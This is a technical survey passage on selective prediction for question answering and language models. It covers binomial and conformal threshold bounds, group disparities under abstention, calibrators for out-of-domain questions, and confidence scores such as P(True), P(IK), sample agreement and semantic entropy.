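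A developer can also avoid dividing δ by choosing the threshold on one set of examples and testing it once on an independent set, as *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes. The developer can try any number of thresholds on the first set, but its examples don't count towards the bound. If the two sets are equally large, a 1% bound takes about 600 error-free examples in total. That is slightly more than dividing δ among ten thresholds would take, but much less than dividing it among a thousand would.

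### The binomial bound for language models

The bound needs only a score and a right-or-wrong label for each answer, so it works for language models too. *COIN* (2025) used it to choose the threshold for question answering. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) tested a similar method, called CIC, on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA, which asks for free-text answers. The score depended on how much ten sampled answers to the same question differed in meaning. Dong and Shinnou used half of the questions for calibration and half for testing, and repeated the split 100 times.

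They compared the exact bound with Hoeffding's, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/2*n*) to the observed error rate. Hoeffding's bound is easy to compute but very loose when errors are rare. For no errors in 300 examples at δ = 0.05, it is 7.1%, while the exact bound is 1.0%. These are some of the results on CommonsenseQA with a target risk of 10%:

| Model | Risk with no abstention | Coverage, Hoeffding | Risk, Hoeffding | Coverage, exact | Risk, exact |
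|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 83.3% | 8.0% | 86.5% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.9% | 50.2% | 7.4% | 62.3% | 9.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 55.1% | 7.4% | 60.8% | 9.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | none | none | 13.2% | 7.1% |

The choice of bound matters more when the target is strict. On TriviaQA with a target of 5%, six of the seven models had no acceptable threshold in any of the 100 splits under Hoeffding's bound. Under the exact bound, four models had one in every split and answered between 57% and 72% of the questions.

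The guarantee proved in the paper doesn't quite apply to these results. The proof divides δ among a list of thresholds chosen in advance, but the printed algorithm tests every calibration score at the full δ and keeps the most permissive one that passes. Dong and Shinnou justify this by fixed-sequence testing, in which the developer starts with a strict threshold, relaxes it step by step and stops at the first failure. That method doesn't have to divide δ, because it can choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes. But the printed algorithm continues after failures, so it can still choose a threshold that passed by chance.

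### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a different guarantee, from a method called conformal risk control. They tested it on Google's Gemini Pro. The model answered each question once, then gave ten more answers at a more random setting. It then judged how many of the ten agreed with its first answer, and that number was the score.

With *n* calibration questions, the rule picks the lowest threshold at which

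(wrong answers given + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target.

The extra 1 counts the next question as a wrong answer. If the next question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, it is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected error rate cannot exceed the target. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 10%, the rule allows nine wrong answers, while the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence allows four.

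With a target of 5%, even this rule needs at least 19 calibration questions, because with fewer the left side exceeds 5% without any errors. In the experiments on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, the system abstained on every question when it had 10 or 15 calibration questions. With 20 and a finer-grained version of the agreement score, it answered 64% of the test questions on average.

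This guarantee limits only the joint error rate, and the risk can be much higher. On TriviaQA, with a target of 10% and 800 calibration questions, the finer-grained score gave a joint error rate of 7.1% and a coverage of 34.7%, so about one in five of the answers given was wrong.

The same rule isn't safe for the risk, which can increase as the threshold rises. The argument requires a loss that never does, such as the joint error rate. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that without this property the method can fail arbitrarily badly. A method called LEC tries to avoid the problem by using a running total. For a 10% target, it subtracts 0.1 for each accepted right answer and adds 0.9 for each accepted wrong answer, then takes the most permissive threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated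 Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, give an exact example in which this rule exceeds its target. The total goes up and down as the threshold moves, so a search over all thresholds can pick one where the total is low only by chance. Their repair starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe with some margin, and searches only a limited number of scores beyond it. When the margin is small, the repair can certify little or no extra coverage.

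### What the guarantee leaves out

All these methods assume that future inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples. A threshold that keeps the error rate within the limit on trivia questions may fail to do so on medical ones, and the calculation would not show the failure.

These guarantees also assume that the labels are correct. For free-text answers, a program usually decides whether an answer matches the reference, and it makes mistakes. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 Temporal Sequences answers by hand and found that a common measure of word overlap had misjudged 45 of them. Asking the model to rate the similarity instead, with a suitable cut-off, reduced this to four. They concluded that the true error rate could still be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one, so a certified error rate of 5% could be as high as 10%.

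A guaranteed error rate also doesn't ensure that a system will answer any questions, since one that always abstains meets every target. On TriviaQA with a 10% target, the system using the simple agreement count abstained on every question once it had 300 or more calibration questions. The count takes only whole values from 0 to 10, and probably too many wrong answers had full agreement for even the strictest threshold to meet the target, a problem that more calibration data can't fix.

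The conformal guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. An average error rate of 5% could mean that one set in five gives 25% and the rest give zero. Lin and Dong's results show a milder version of this. LEC's average risk was between 14.5% and 14.8%, just under the 15% target, but the risk exceeded the target in 18% to 27% of the splits. Their own method also requires every stricter threshold to pass, which lowered the share of splits over the target to between 7% and 14% but reduced coverage by about three percentage points. It guarantees the target only as the amount of calibration data approaches infinity.

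The binomial guarantee limits how often a calibration set produces a threshold whose true risk exceeds the target, but a set that produces no threshold counts as a success. When few sets produce a threshold, those that do may mostly be sets that contain unusually few errors by chance. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA with a target of 5%, Dong and Shinnou's method found a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average risk in those 14 was 5.5%. A developer who finds a threshold for a demanding target on a weak model should check it on new data.

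### Groups that abstention leaves behind

Even with an ideal calibration set, the guaranteed risk is an average over everyone the system answers. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) examined how selective classification performs within groups. They used five datasets in which some feature is correlated with the label but doesn't determine it. In one set of chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, including the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

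On all five datasets, raising the threshold increased the average accuracy of the accepted answers, but the group with the lowest accuracy benefited less or not at all. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, which tests hair colour classification in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more. The results were similar with softmax and dropout scores.

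To test whether this was just a side effect of the groups' different starting accuracies, Jones and colleagues compared each real system with a hypothetical one that keeps the same number of right and wrong answers at each threshold but picks them at random, regardless of group. The real systems were substantially less accurate on the worst group, so the confidence scores themselves favoured the groups that already did well.

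Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the margin, which is an answer's confidence, made negative if the answer is wrong. A threshold removes the margins close to zero and leaves the two tails. Suppose each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One group's curve is centred on 1.5, so 93% of its answers are right, and a threshold of 1 raises that to 99%. Another group's curve is centred on −0.5, so only 31% of its answers are right. The same threshold leaves more of this group's wrong answers than its right ones, and its accuracy falls to 18%. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a wide class of symmetric curves, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

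This suggests reducing the gap before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues retrained the networks with group DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The groups then had similar accuracies before any abstention, and abstaining raised the worst group's accuracy on every dataset at close to the rate of the random comparison.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, which many datasets lack. A developer who has group labels only for the calibration data can still detect the problem by computing the binomial bound separately for each group. Certifying a risk near 1% then takes several hundred accepted examples from each group, and a small group may not have that many.

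## Question answering systems that abstain on unfamiliar questions

A guaranteed error rate holds only while new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Users of search engines and assistants ask whatever they like, so a question answering system keeps receiving kinds of questions that its developer never tested.

### Earlier systems that could decline

The organisers of public contests had to decide how to score blank answers. TREC, a US series of evaluations, first let question answering systems leave questions blank in 2001. In 2002 it required systems to answer every question and rank their answers by confidence. The score was the average share of right answers among the top one, the top two and so on, which equals one minus the AURC. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011) report in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response* that TREC then went back to plain accuracy, which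 never rewards a blank.

Their own score, c@1, does reward one, and CLEF, a European series of evaluations, used it. If a system gets *R* of *n* questions right and leaves *U* blank,

c@1 = (*R* + *U* × *R*/*n*) / *n*.

Each blank therefore counts as *R*/*n* of a right answer, where *R*/*n* is the system's accuracy. On the 500 questions of CLEF 2009, one system got 237 right and 156 wrong and left 107 blank. Its accuracy was 0.47 and its c@1 was 0.58. Another got 236 right and 264 wrong, and scored 0.47 on both measures. Oddly, the best threshold under c@1 depends on how good the system is, whereas Chow's depends only on the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions. The first system would gain from one more blank only if its chance of being right on that question was below 237/(500 + 107), or 39%. With half as many right answers and the same number of blanks, that threshold would be about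 20%.

IBM built its Watson system to play the US television quiz *Jeopardy!*, in which a right answer adds the value of a clue to the contestant's score and a wrong one subtracts it. By the exam formula, the confidence threshold that maximises the expected score is 50%, and Watson's default was close to that. Murdock and Tesauro's *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson* describes how the system calculated its confidence. Hundreds of algorithms scored the evidence for each candidate answer, such as whether it was the right type of thing or fitted the dates in the clue. A logistic regression, fitted to 25,000 old clues, then turned the weighted sum of those scores into a probability that the candidate was correct.

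Watson's threshold changed late in a game because maximising the expected score is not quite the same as maximising the chance of winning. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014) gives an example with one $2,000 clue left before the final round and opponents on $13,000 and $6,600. Watson's best threshold was 12% with a score just below $13,000 and 65% with a score just above it.

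Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, plotted the share of Watson's answers that were right against the share of clues it answered, which is a risk-coverage curve with accuracy in place of risk. When Watson answered 70% of the clues, about 85% of its answers were right. In 2008 they also tested the system on TREC questions, where its accuracy was about 35%, compared with above 50% on *Jeopardy!* clues. Accuracy on TREC rose above 60% after they added components built for TREC and refitted the ranking of answers on TREC questions, a fix that requires labelled questions from the new source.

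By 2018 neural networks were answering questions by marking a stretch of text in a given passage. Their main test was SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which every question had an answer in its passage. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid people to add 53,775 questions that the passage could not answer, though it contained something that looked like an answer. One of these questions asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whales. The passage mentions the treaty without naming it, but soon afterward names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which a system could mistake for the answer.

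Models for the SQuAD 2.0 test estimated the probability that the passage held no answer, and abstained when that probability exceeded a tuned threshold. The best early model scored 66.3 on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. People scored 89.5, and a system that always abstained would have scored 48.9. Later models beat the human score, but *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading* (2023) cites evidence that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 do poorly on questions from other sources.

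### Training on one source and testing on two

SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a model notices that nobody could answer. Kamath and colleagues studied a different situation, in which every question has an answer but the model may get it wrong because the question is unlike those it trained on. They needed three sources of questions:

- **The source data**, a large set on which the developer trains the question answering model.
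- **A known outside dataset**, from which the developer has a small labelled sample.
- **An unknown outside dataset**, which the developer never sees before the test.

Kamath and colleagues trained BERT-base, a network that had already learned from general text, on the original SQuAD. This source dataset has no unanswerable questions. Five other datasets took turns as the known and the unknown dataset, giving 20 pairings. Each test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from the unknown dataset, to imitate users who only sometimes ask what the developer expected. An answer counted as right only if it matched a reference answer exactly.

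The datasets differ in both their questions and their passages:

| Dataset | Questions and passages | Accuracy after training on SQuAD | Accuracy after adding 2,000 of its own examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Written about Wikipedia paragraphs | 81.0% | |
| TriviaQA | Trivia, with web snippets | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts, with short Wikipedia passages | 44.9% | 53.6% |
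| Natural Questions | Real search queries, with Wikipedia passages | 42.8% | 54.9% |
| NewsQA | Questions about news articles | 40.5% | 44.0% |
| SearchQA | *Jeopardy!* clues, with web snippets | 18.0% | 59.8% |

The model's accuracy on unfamiliar questions averages 39%, so a system that abstained on all of them would withhold many right answers. When the model answers every question in the mixed test, it gets about 60% right. If a user wants 80% of the given answers to be right, a perfect selector would give all the right answers, then add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of the answers given. Its coverage would be 60/0.8, or 75%, and no confidence score can reach higher coverage at that accuracy with this model.

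### The calibrator

Kamath and colleagues compared two ways to score a model's confidence in its answer. The baseline was softmax confidence, the highest probability the model gives to any stretch of the passage. The alternative used a second model, which they called a calibrator, trained to predict the probability that the first model's answer was right. The calibrator changed the confidence scores but left the answers the same.

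The calibrator was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data. It used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer, and the five highest softmax probabilities. None of them describes what the question is about. Kamath and colleagues trained the forest on 1,600 SQuAD questions that the first model had not been trained on and 1,600 questions from the known outside dataset. They used another 400 from each dataset to choose its settings. They also trained a second version on the same total number of questions, all from SQuAD.

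These are the averages over the pairings:

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.2% | 21.1% | 0.205 |
| Softmax, with the known outside data added to the model's own training | 51.8% | 22.8% | 0.196 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% | 0.193 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known outside data | 56.1% | 29.4% | 0.185 |
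| Perfect selector | 74.9% | 66.6% | 0.096 |

A few thousand outside questions were thus more useful for training the calibrator than for training the model. This held for every amount of outside data that Kamath and colleagues tried.

The best calibrator gained 7.8 points of coverage over softmax at 80% accuracy, but only 2.4 of those points came from adding data from another domain to its training. The other 5.4 came from training a calibrator at all. This may be partly because a calibrator uses more of the softmax output. Softmax confidence treats a top probability of 0.6 the same whether the runner-up has 0.35, which suggests two rival answers, or the rest is spread thinly. Removing the second to fifth probabilities lowered the best calibrator's coverage from 56.1% to 54.3%.

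Removing the passage length lowered it more, to 51.7%. Longer passages contain more possible wrong answers, but length also differs between datasets, so it is a partial clue to which dataset a question came from. That clue works only if the unknown dataset's passages resemble the known one's. The calibrator beat softmax in every pairing, with the largest gains between similar datasets. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets, helped each other most. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, probably because only HotpotQA concentrates on questions that combine several facts.

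Kamath and colleagues also tried dropout. Averaging the answer's probability over 30 runs of the network gave 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy, slightly more than the best calibrator without dropout, and required no outside data. Using the variance between runs as the score gave only 24.5%, while a calibrator with dropout features reached 60.0%. Dropout with 30 runs requires 30 times the computation and access to the inside of the network, which a developer who rents a model through an online interface may not have.

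### Why one threshold cannot serve both kinds of question

Softmax confidence fell on unfamiliar questions, but not by enough. When the model's top probability was 0.6, its answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time elsewhere. A confidence threshold treats these answers the same, so if it accepts 100 of each, about 125 of the 200 are right. A selector that could tell them apart would accept the SQuAD answers and replace the others with unfamiliar answers that had higher scores.

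Much of this gap is underconfidence on SQuAD, which comes from how the test is scored. Each SQuAD training question has one reference answer, but test questions have several, and matching any of them counts as correct. When Kamath and colleagues allowed only one, the model was well calibrated on SQuAD but still overconfident on other datasets. Either kind of miscalibration distorts the ranking of answers by confidence when SQuAD questions are mixed with others.

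Kamath and colleagues report how many of the answered questions came from each half of the test. Combined with the coverage figures, this gives roughly the following at 80% accuracy:

| | Softmax | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of SQuAD questions answered | 59% | 76% |
| Accuracy on those | 92% | 89% |
| Share of unfamiliar questions answered | 37% | 36% |
| Accuracy on those | 58% | 60% |

Nearly all the extra coverage went to familiar questions. With softmax, a threshold high enough to reject bad answers to unfamiliar questions also rejected good answers to SQuAD questions. The calibrator let many of those good answers through. People with unfamiliar questions got answers about as often as before, and those answers were still wrong 40% of the time. The 80% accuracy is an average over both groups of users, and only those with familiar questions get it. Jones and colleagues found the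 same kind of imbalance between groups of patients and between groups of photographs.

An alternative is to detect unfamiliar questions and refuse them. Kamath and colleagues trained such a detector on the same seven features and used its output as the confidence score, but coverage at 80% accuracy was only 37.9%. A perfect detector would have done better, since answering every SQuAD question and nothing else gives 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. Softmax confidence achieved slightly less coverage than that, which shows how badly the mixture of questions damaged its ranking. But even a perfect detector could not reach 90% accuracy, because it cannot identify the model's mistakes on SQuAD.

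### Someone still has to choose the threshold

The coverage figures are measured on the test curves at the thresholds where accuracy on the mixed test is 80% or 90%. A developer who has never seen the unknown questions cannot find those thresholds.

Suppose the developer uses SQuAD questions to set a softmax threshold with a target accuracy of 80%. The model already answers 81% of them correctly, so the developer would set no threshold. In use, the system would answer every question and be right 60% of the time. A calibrator is less prone to this problem because a given score corresponds to more similar accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Kamath and colleagues' plots show a smaller gap between the two for the calibrator than for softmax, although the calibrator never trained on the unknown dataset. The plots do not show that the gap is small enough to guarantee an error rate.

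### Where the advantage disappears

The calibrator beat softmax confidence because the test mixed SQuAD questions with unfamiliar ones. Kamath and colleagues varied the mixture from all SQuAD to all unfamiliar questions, changing the calibrator's training data to match, and the two methods performed almost equally at both ends. This is because overconfidence that is similar on every question doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. A company whose users all ask about one new subject can therefore keep softmax confidence and set a new threshold using labelled questions about that subject.

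If examples from the domain that users will ask about are available, retraining the question answering model on them works better than using them to train a calibrator. Kamath and colleagues found that adding such examples to the model's training data and using softmax gave an AURC of 0.164, against 0.179 for a calibrator trained on them. Retraining can correct wrong answers that a calibrator could only withhold. On SearchQA, it raised accuracy from 18% to 60%.

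Some of the answers counted as errors were acceptable. For each of two pairings of known and unknown datasets, Kamath and colleagues read 100 answers that the calibrator had accepted with high confidence but the test had marked wrong. With NewsQA as the known dataset and TriviaQA as the unknown one, 62% were valid alternative answers or differed from the reference only in where the marked text began or ended. With HotpotQA as the unknown dataset, the figure was 34%. These shares do not apply to errors in general, because the answers came from the 1,000 most confident ones, where unfairly marked answers are likely to be more common. They do mean that the true risk among confident answers was lower than the curves show, and that strict marking caused part of the apparent overconfidence.

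The calibrator would also have withheld some right answers, and these mistakes were often reasonable too. In 65% of those from HotpotQA, the passage contained only one plausible answer to the question, so the model may have found it by elimination. In a quarter of those from TriviaQA, the passage didn't contain enough evidence for the answer. A confidence score that reflects the evidence should be low in such cases, even though the test rewards a high one.

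Training on unanswerable questions did not help. When Kamath and colleagues retrained the model on SQuAD 2.0 and repeated the experiment, the calibrator's AURC was 0.184 instead of 0.185, and softmax confidence got slightly worse, from 0.205 to 0.208. They also tried using low confidence to flag the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. Even with the best-scoring threshold, the calibrator got 54.0% of the questions right and softmax 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for always choosing the more common outcome.

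The two tasks differ in what makes a question hard. An unanswerable SQuAD question has familiar wording and is about a familiar kind of passage, but the passage contains a plausible wrong answer. A HotpotQA question may be unfamiliar, but the model may still answer it correctly. A developer who wants a system to do both tasks has to train and test it for each.

### What the follow-up studies add

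Kamath and colleagues used one model, so it was unclear whether a stronger one would be better at ranking its answers by confidence. *The Art of Abstention* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2021) compared an LSTM, an older type of network, with several versions of BERT on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The more accurate models had fewer pairs in which a wrong answer got higher confidence than a right one. Xin and colleagues concluded that stronger models give better answers and better confidence scores.

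That is only partly right. They divided the number of reversed pairs by all pairs of examples, so a model with fewer errors gets a better figure even if its ranking is no better. Dividing by the pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer turns their results into AUROC:

| Model | Accuracy, question and sentence (QNLI) | AUROC | Accuracy, inference (MNLI) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 62.7% | 0.62 | 65.4% | 0.70 |
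| BERT-base | 91.6% | 0.85 | 84.9% | 0.80 |
| BERT-large | 92.0% | 0.86 | 86.4% | 0.79 |

Moving from the LSTM to BERT improved the ranking a great deal, but moving from the smaller BERT to the larger one did not. Rabanser and Papernot's figures for two sizes of Gemma similarly showed better answers from the larger model but no better ranking.

Xin and colleagues also changed the training by adding a penalty whenever the model was more confident on a training example it got wrong than on one it got right. The penalty was the square of the difference in confidence. This lowered AURC by about 10% with no extra computation when the model is in use, but the gain was uneven. On QNLI, one version of the penalty reduced BERT-base's AURC by 11% and another increased it by 2%.

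Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) ran a broader test in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*. They trained BERT-base to answer questions, detect duplicate questions or sentences, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested it on 17 datasets, some familiar, some from other sources, and some adversarial, meaning built to fool models. An adversarial test of duplicate detection might pair "The dog bit the man" with "The man bit the dog". None of the confidence scores they tested was consistently and considerably better than softmax across these three kinds of dataset.

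On familiar data, most methods helped a little. Dropout, for example, lowered AURC by an average of 0.28 percentage points on the inference datasets. The gains were negligible on data from other sources. On adversarial data, every method did worse than softmax, and dropout raised AURC by 1.76 points on duplicate detection. Varshney and colleagues suggest that averaging the predictions of the thinned networks makes the confidence worse when most of those networks get the answer wrong.

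This result is compatible with the calibrator's earlier success because the experiments differed. Varshney and colleagues trained all their calibrators on familiar data only, without the outside examples that Kamath and colleagues supplied. They also appear to have scored each unfamiliar dataset separately, without mixing in familiar questions, and Kamath and colleagues had already found no advantage on unmixed data. Together, the two papers suggest that a calibrator is worth training mainly for a system whose users ask both familiar and unfamiliar questions.

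The calibrator's design also matters. On one inference dataset, BERT was right 94% of the time when it answered "entailment" and 76% of the time when it answered "neutral". A random forest given the predicted label could use this difference. Fumera and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class for the same reason. A calibrator given the full text did worse than softmax in nearly all cases. But *Towards Improving Selective Prediction Ability of NLP Systems* (Varshney, 2020) describes a learned calibrator that beat softmax by 15.8% on familiar inference data and 5.6% on unfamiliar inference data. For duplicate detection, the gains were 6.2% and 13.9%.

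### Larger models

BERT-base is far smaller than current language models, and it learned question answering from a single dataset. The calibrator's most useful single feature, passage length, doesn't exist when an assistant answers from memory. The 2020 coverage figures are therefore weak evidence of how current systems would perform. But any of these systems could have the same underlying problem, a score that corresponds to different levels of accuracy on different kinds of questions.

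Recent evidence suggests that large models still attempt too much. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem themselves or hand it to a stronger system. They had each model try every problem five times to find out which ones it could solve. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

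They scored the decisions with macro F1, which averages how well a model identifies the problems it can solve and how well it identifies those it can't. A model that could solve 80% of the problems and always chose to try would get 0.44. Without special training, four Qwen3 models scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on mathematics and between 0.42 and 0.46 on science, little better than always trying. Size made no difference between the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters and scored 0.53 on mathematics, and the largest, which has 14 billion and scored 0.51. Two OLMo2 models did better on mathematics, with 0.74 and 0.67, so the weakness varies between model families.

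The model made these decisions before writing anything. On mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, methods that used only the question scored at most 0.57. Using the lowest probability the model gave to any word or word fragment in one written answer scored 0.76. So a model can produce useful evidence about its own errors while making poor decisions about what to attempt. Yang and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning raised the Qwen3 models' scores on mathematics to between 0.75 and 0.80, and that the improvement extended to subjects and datasets outside the training data.

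Attempting too many questions is a different fault from the one in the BERT experiment, where the model was more overconfident on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. That uneven overconfidence is harder to test for in a large model, because its training text covers so much, and is so rarely published, that it is hard to tell which questions are unfamiliar. Questions about rare names, recent events or a company's internal documents are reasonable candidates. A developer can take a labelled set of such questions and a labelled set of ordinary ones, and compare how often answers with about the same confidence are right in each.

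## Confidence in answers written by language models

Such a comparison requires a confidence score for every answer. BERT's softmax gave one to each candidate span of the passage, but a language model that writes its own answer has no fixed list of candidates to score.

### Why the probability of an answer misleads

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact text, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

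The probability of a text can understate a model's confidence in its answer, because the same answer can take many forms. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The most probable text has a probability of only 0.5, although the two texts that answer Paris have a combined probability of 0.9. If the second text were "Rome" instead, the most probable text would still have a probability of 0.5, but the total for Paris would fall to 0.5.

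The probability of an answer also falls with its length. If every token has a probability of 90%, a three-token answer has a probability of 73% and a twenty-token answer has a probability of 12%. A threshold on this probability would mostly withhold long answers.

The usual correction for length is the mean log-probability, which averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. Both answers then get the same score, equivalent to 0.9 per token. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But averaging doesn't solve the problem of paraphrases, and it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a ten-token sentence gives a date, with a probability of 0.3 for the year and 0.99 for each of the other nine tokens. The average is equivalent to 0.88 per token, so the sentence ranks above a one-word answer with a probability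 of 0.85.

Both problems disappear when the question lists lettered options, because the answer is then a single token such as "B". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's largest model at the time, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of questions in this format. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made the model less accurate and less well calibrated.

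### Asking the model about its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues used the same format to score free-text answers. The model first writes an answer. They then show it the question and its answer in a second prompt, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score, which they called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "A". The wording of the answer matters less, because the model evaluates its meaning. The method adds only one short prompt.

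With no examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 50%. Adding twenty worked examples made the scores reasonably well calibrated, but did less to improve how they ranked the answers. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible. Showing a model five of its sampled answers before it judged one of them improved its judgments of short answers, but helped less with computer programs and worked solutions to mathematics problems.

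P(True) has done much worse with some other models. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of it on Google's PaLM with real search queries. At 80% accuracy, its coverage was 9%, compared with 44% for the plain probability of the answer. The method depends on the model's ability to judge answers and on the wording of the prompt, so a good result with one model may not carry over to another.

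Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". For each training question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and used the share that were right as the target. They then added an output to the model and trained the whole network to predict that share from the question alone. The sampling is needed only for training, so a system that uses the score can abstain without generating an answer.

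The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions that the 52-billion-parameter model answered correctly more than half the time from the others:

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
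| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but badly to story completion, where the scores were uniformly low, so a threshold set on trivia would probably have withheld nearly every answer. Neither version was trained on the mathematics word problems, so the improvement in the last row suggests that more varied training also helps with unfamiliar questions.

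P(IK) may partly measure how hard a question is for any model. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability, the models were only somewhat better at predicting their own successes than each other's. P(IK) is still useful for deciding when to withhold an answer, because models are more likely to get hard questions wrong. P(IK) also increased when the prompt included a relevant document, although the training questions had come without documents.

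### Agreement among samples

A developer can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answer changes, instead of asking it for a judgement. Cole and colleagues took PaLM's main answer, then sampled ten more with some randomness. They scored confidence as the share of the ten that matched the main answer exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation. They also tested Flan-PaLM, a version trained to follow instructions.

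The table gives coverage at 80% accuracy. The last column gives the highest coverage that any score could achieve, which is the model's accuracy divided by 0.8.

| Model and questions | Probability of the answer | Agreement | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, trivia | 87.6% | 88.1% | 91% |
| PaLM, clear search queries | 44.2% | 45.4% | 65% |
| PaLM, ambiguous search queries | 17.4% | 26.2% | 56% |
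| Flan-PaLM, clear search queries | 70.7% | 71.2% | 82% |
| Flan-PaLM, ambiguous search queries | 27.3% | 52.9% | 72% |

On trivia and clear queries, agreement was hardly better than the answer's probability, although it required ten extra answers. On ambiguous queries, such as "Where does the new fallout game take place?", agreement nearly doubled Flan-PaLM's coverage. This second comparison slightly favours agreement, because the model wrote out its interpretation of the question before answering, and Cole and colleagues note that this longer text makes the probability less useful. Agreement was measured on the final answers alone.

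Fewer than ten samples can be enough. On ambiguous queries, PaLM's coverage rose from 16.7% with three samples to 24.3% with five and 26.9% with eight, but did not improve with ten.

### Semantic entropy

Exact matching works for names and dates, but two full sentences that give the same answer rarely match word for word. Kuhn and colleagues therefore grouped the samples by meaning. They used a smaller language model, trained to detect whether one statement follows from another, and put two answers in the same group if each followed from the other in the context of the question. Its classifications matched hand labels for 93% of pairs from TriviaQA and 96% from CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Grouping ten answers takes at most 45 comparisons, which take little computation compared with generating the answers.

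The score is the entropy of the groups, which is low when most samples share one meaning. Kuhn and colleagues weighted each group by the probabilities of its answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also tested a simpler version that only counts the answers, and found that it worked about as well. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia ten times:

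| Meaning | Some of the wordings | Samples | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra", "It's Canberra" | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | "Sydney", "The capital is Sydney" | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The last column adds up to a semantic entropy of 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten samples meant the same thing, and 2.30 if they had ten different meanings. Without grouping the samples by meaning, ten different wordings would give 2.30 even if they all meant Canberra. The system abstains when the entropy is above a threshold.

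Entropy measures how spread out the samples are, regardless of which answer the system is about to give. If that main answer were "Sydney", the entropy would still be 0.90, but the share of samples that agree with the main answer in meaning would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. This difference should rarely matter, because the main answer is usually also the most common one among the samples.

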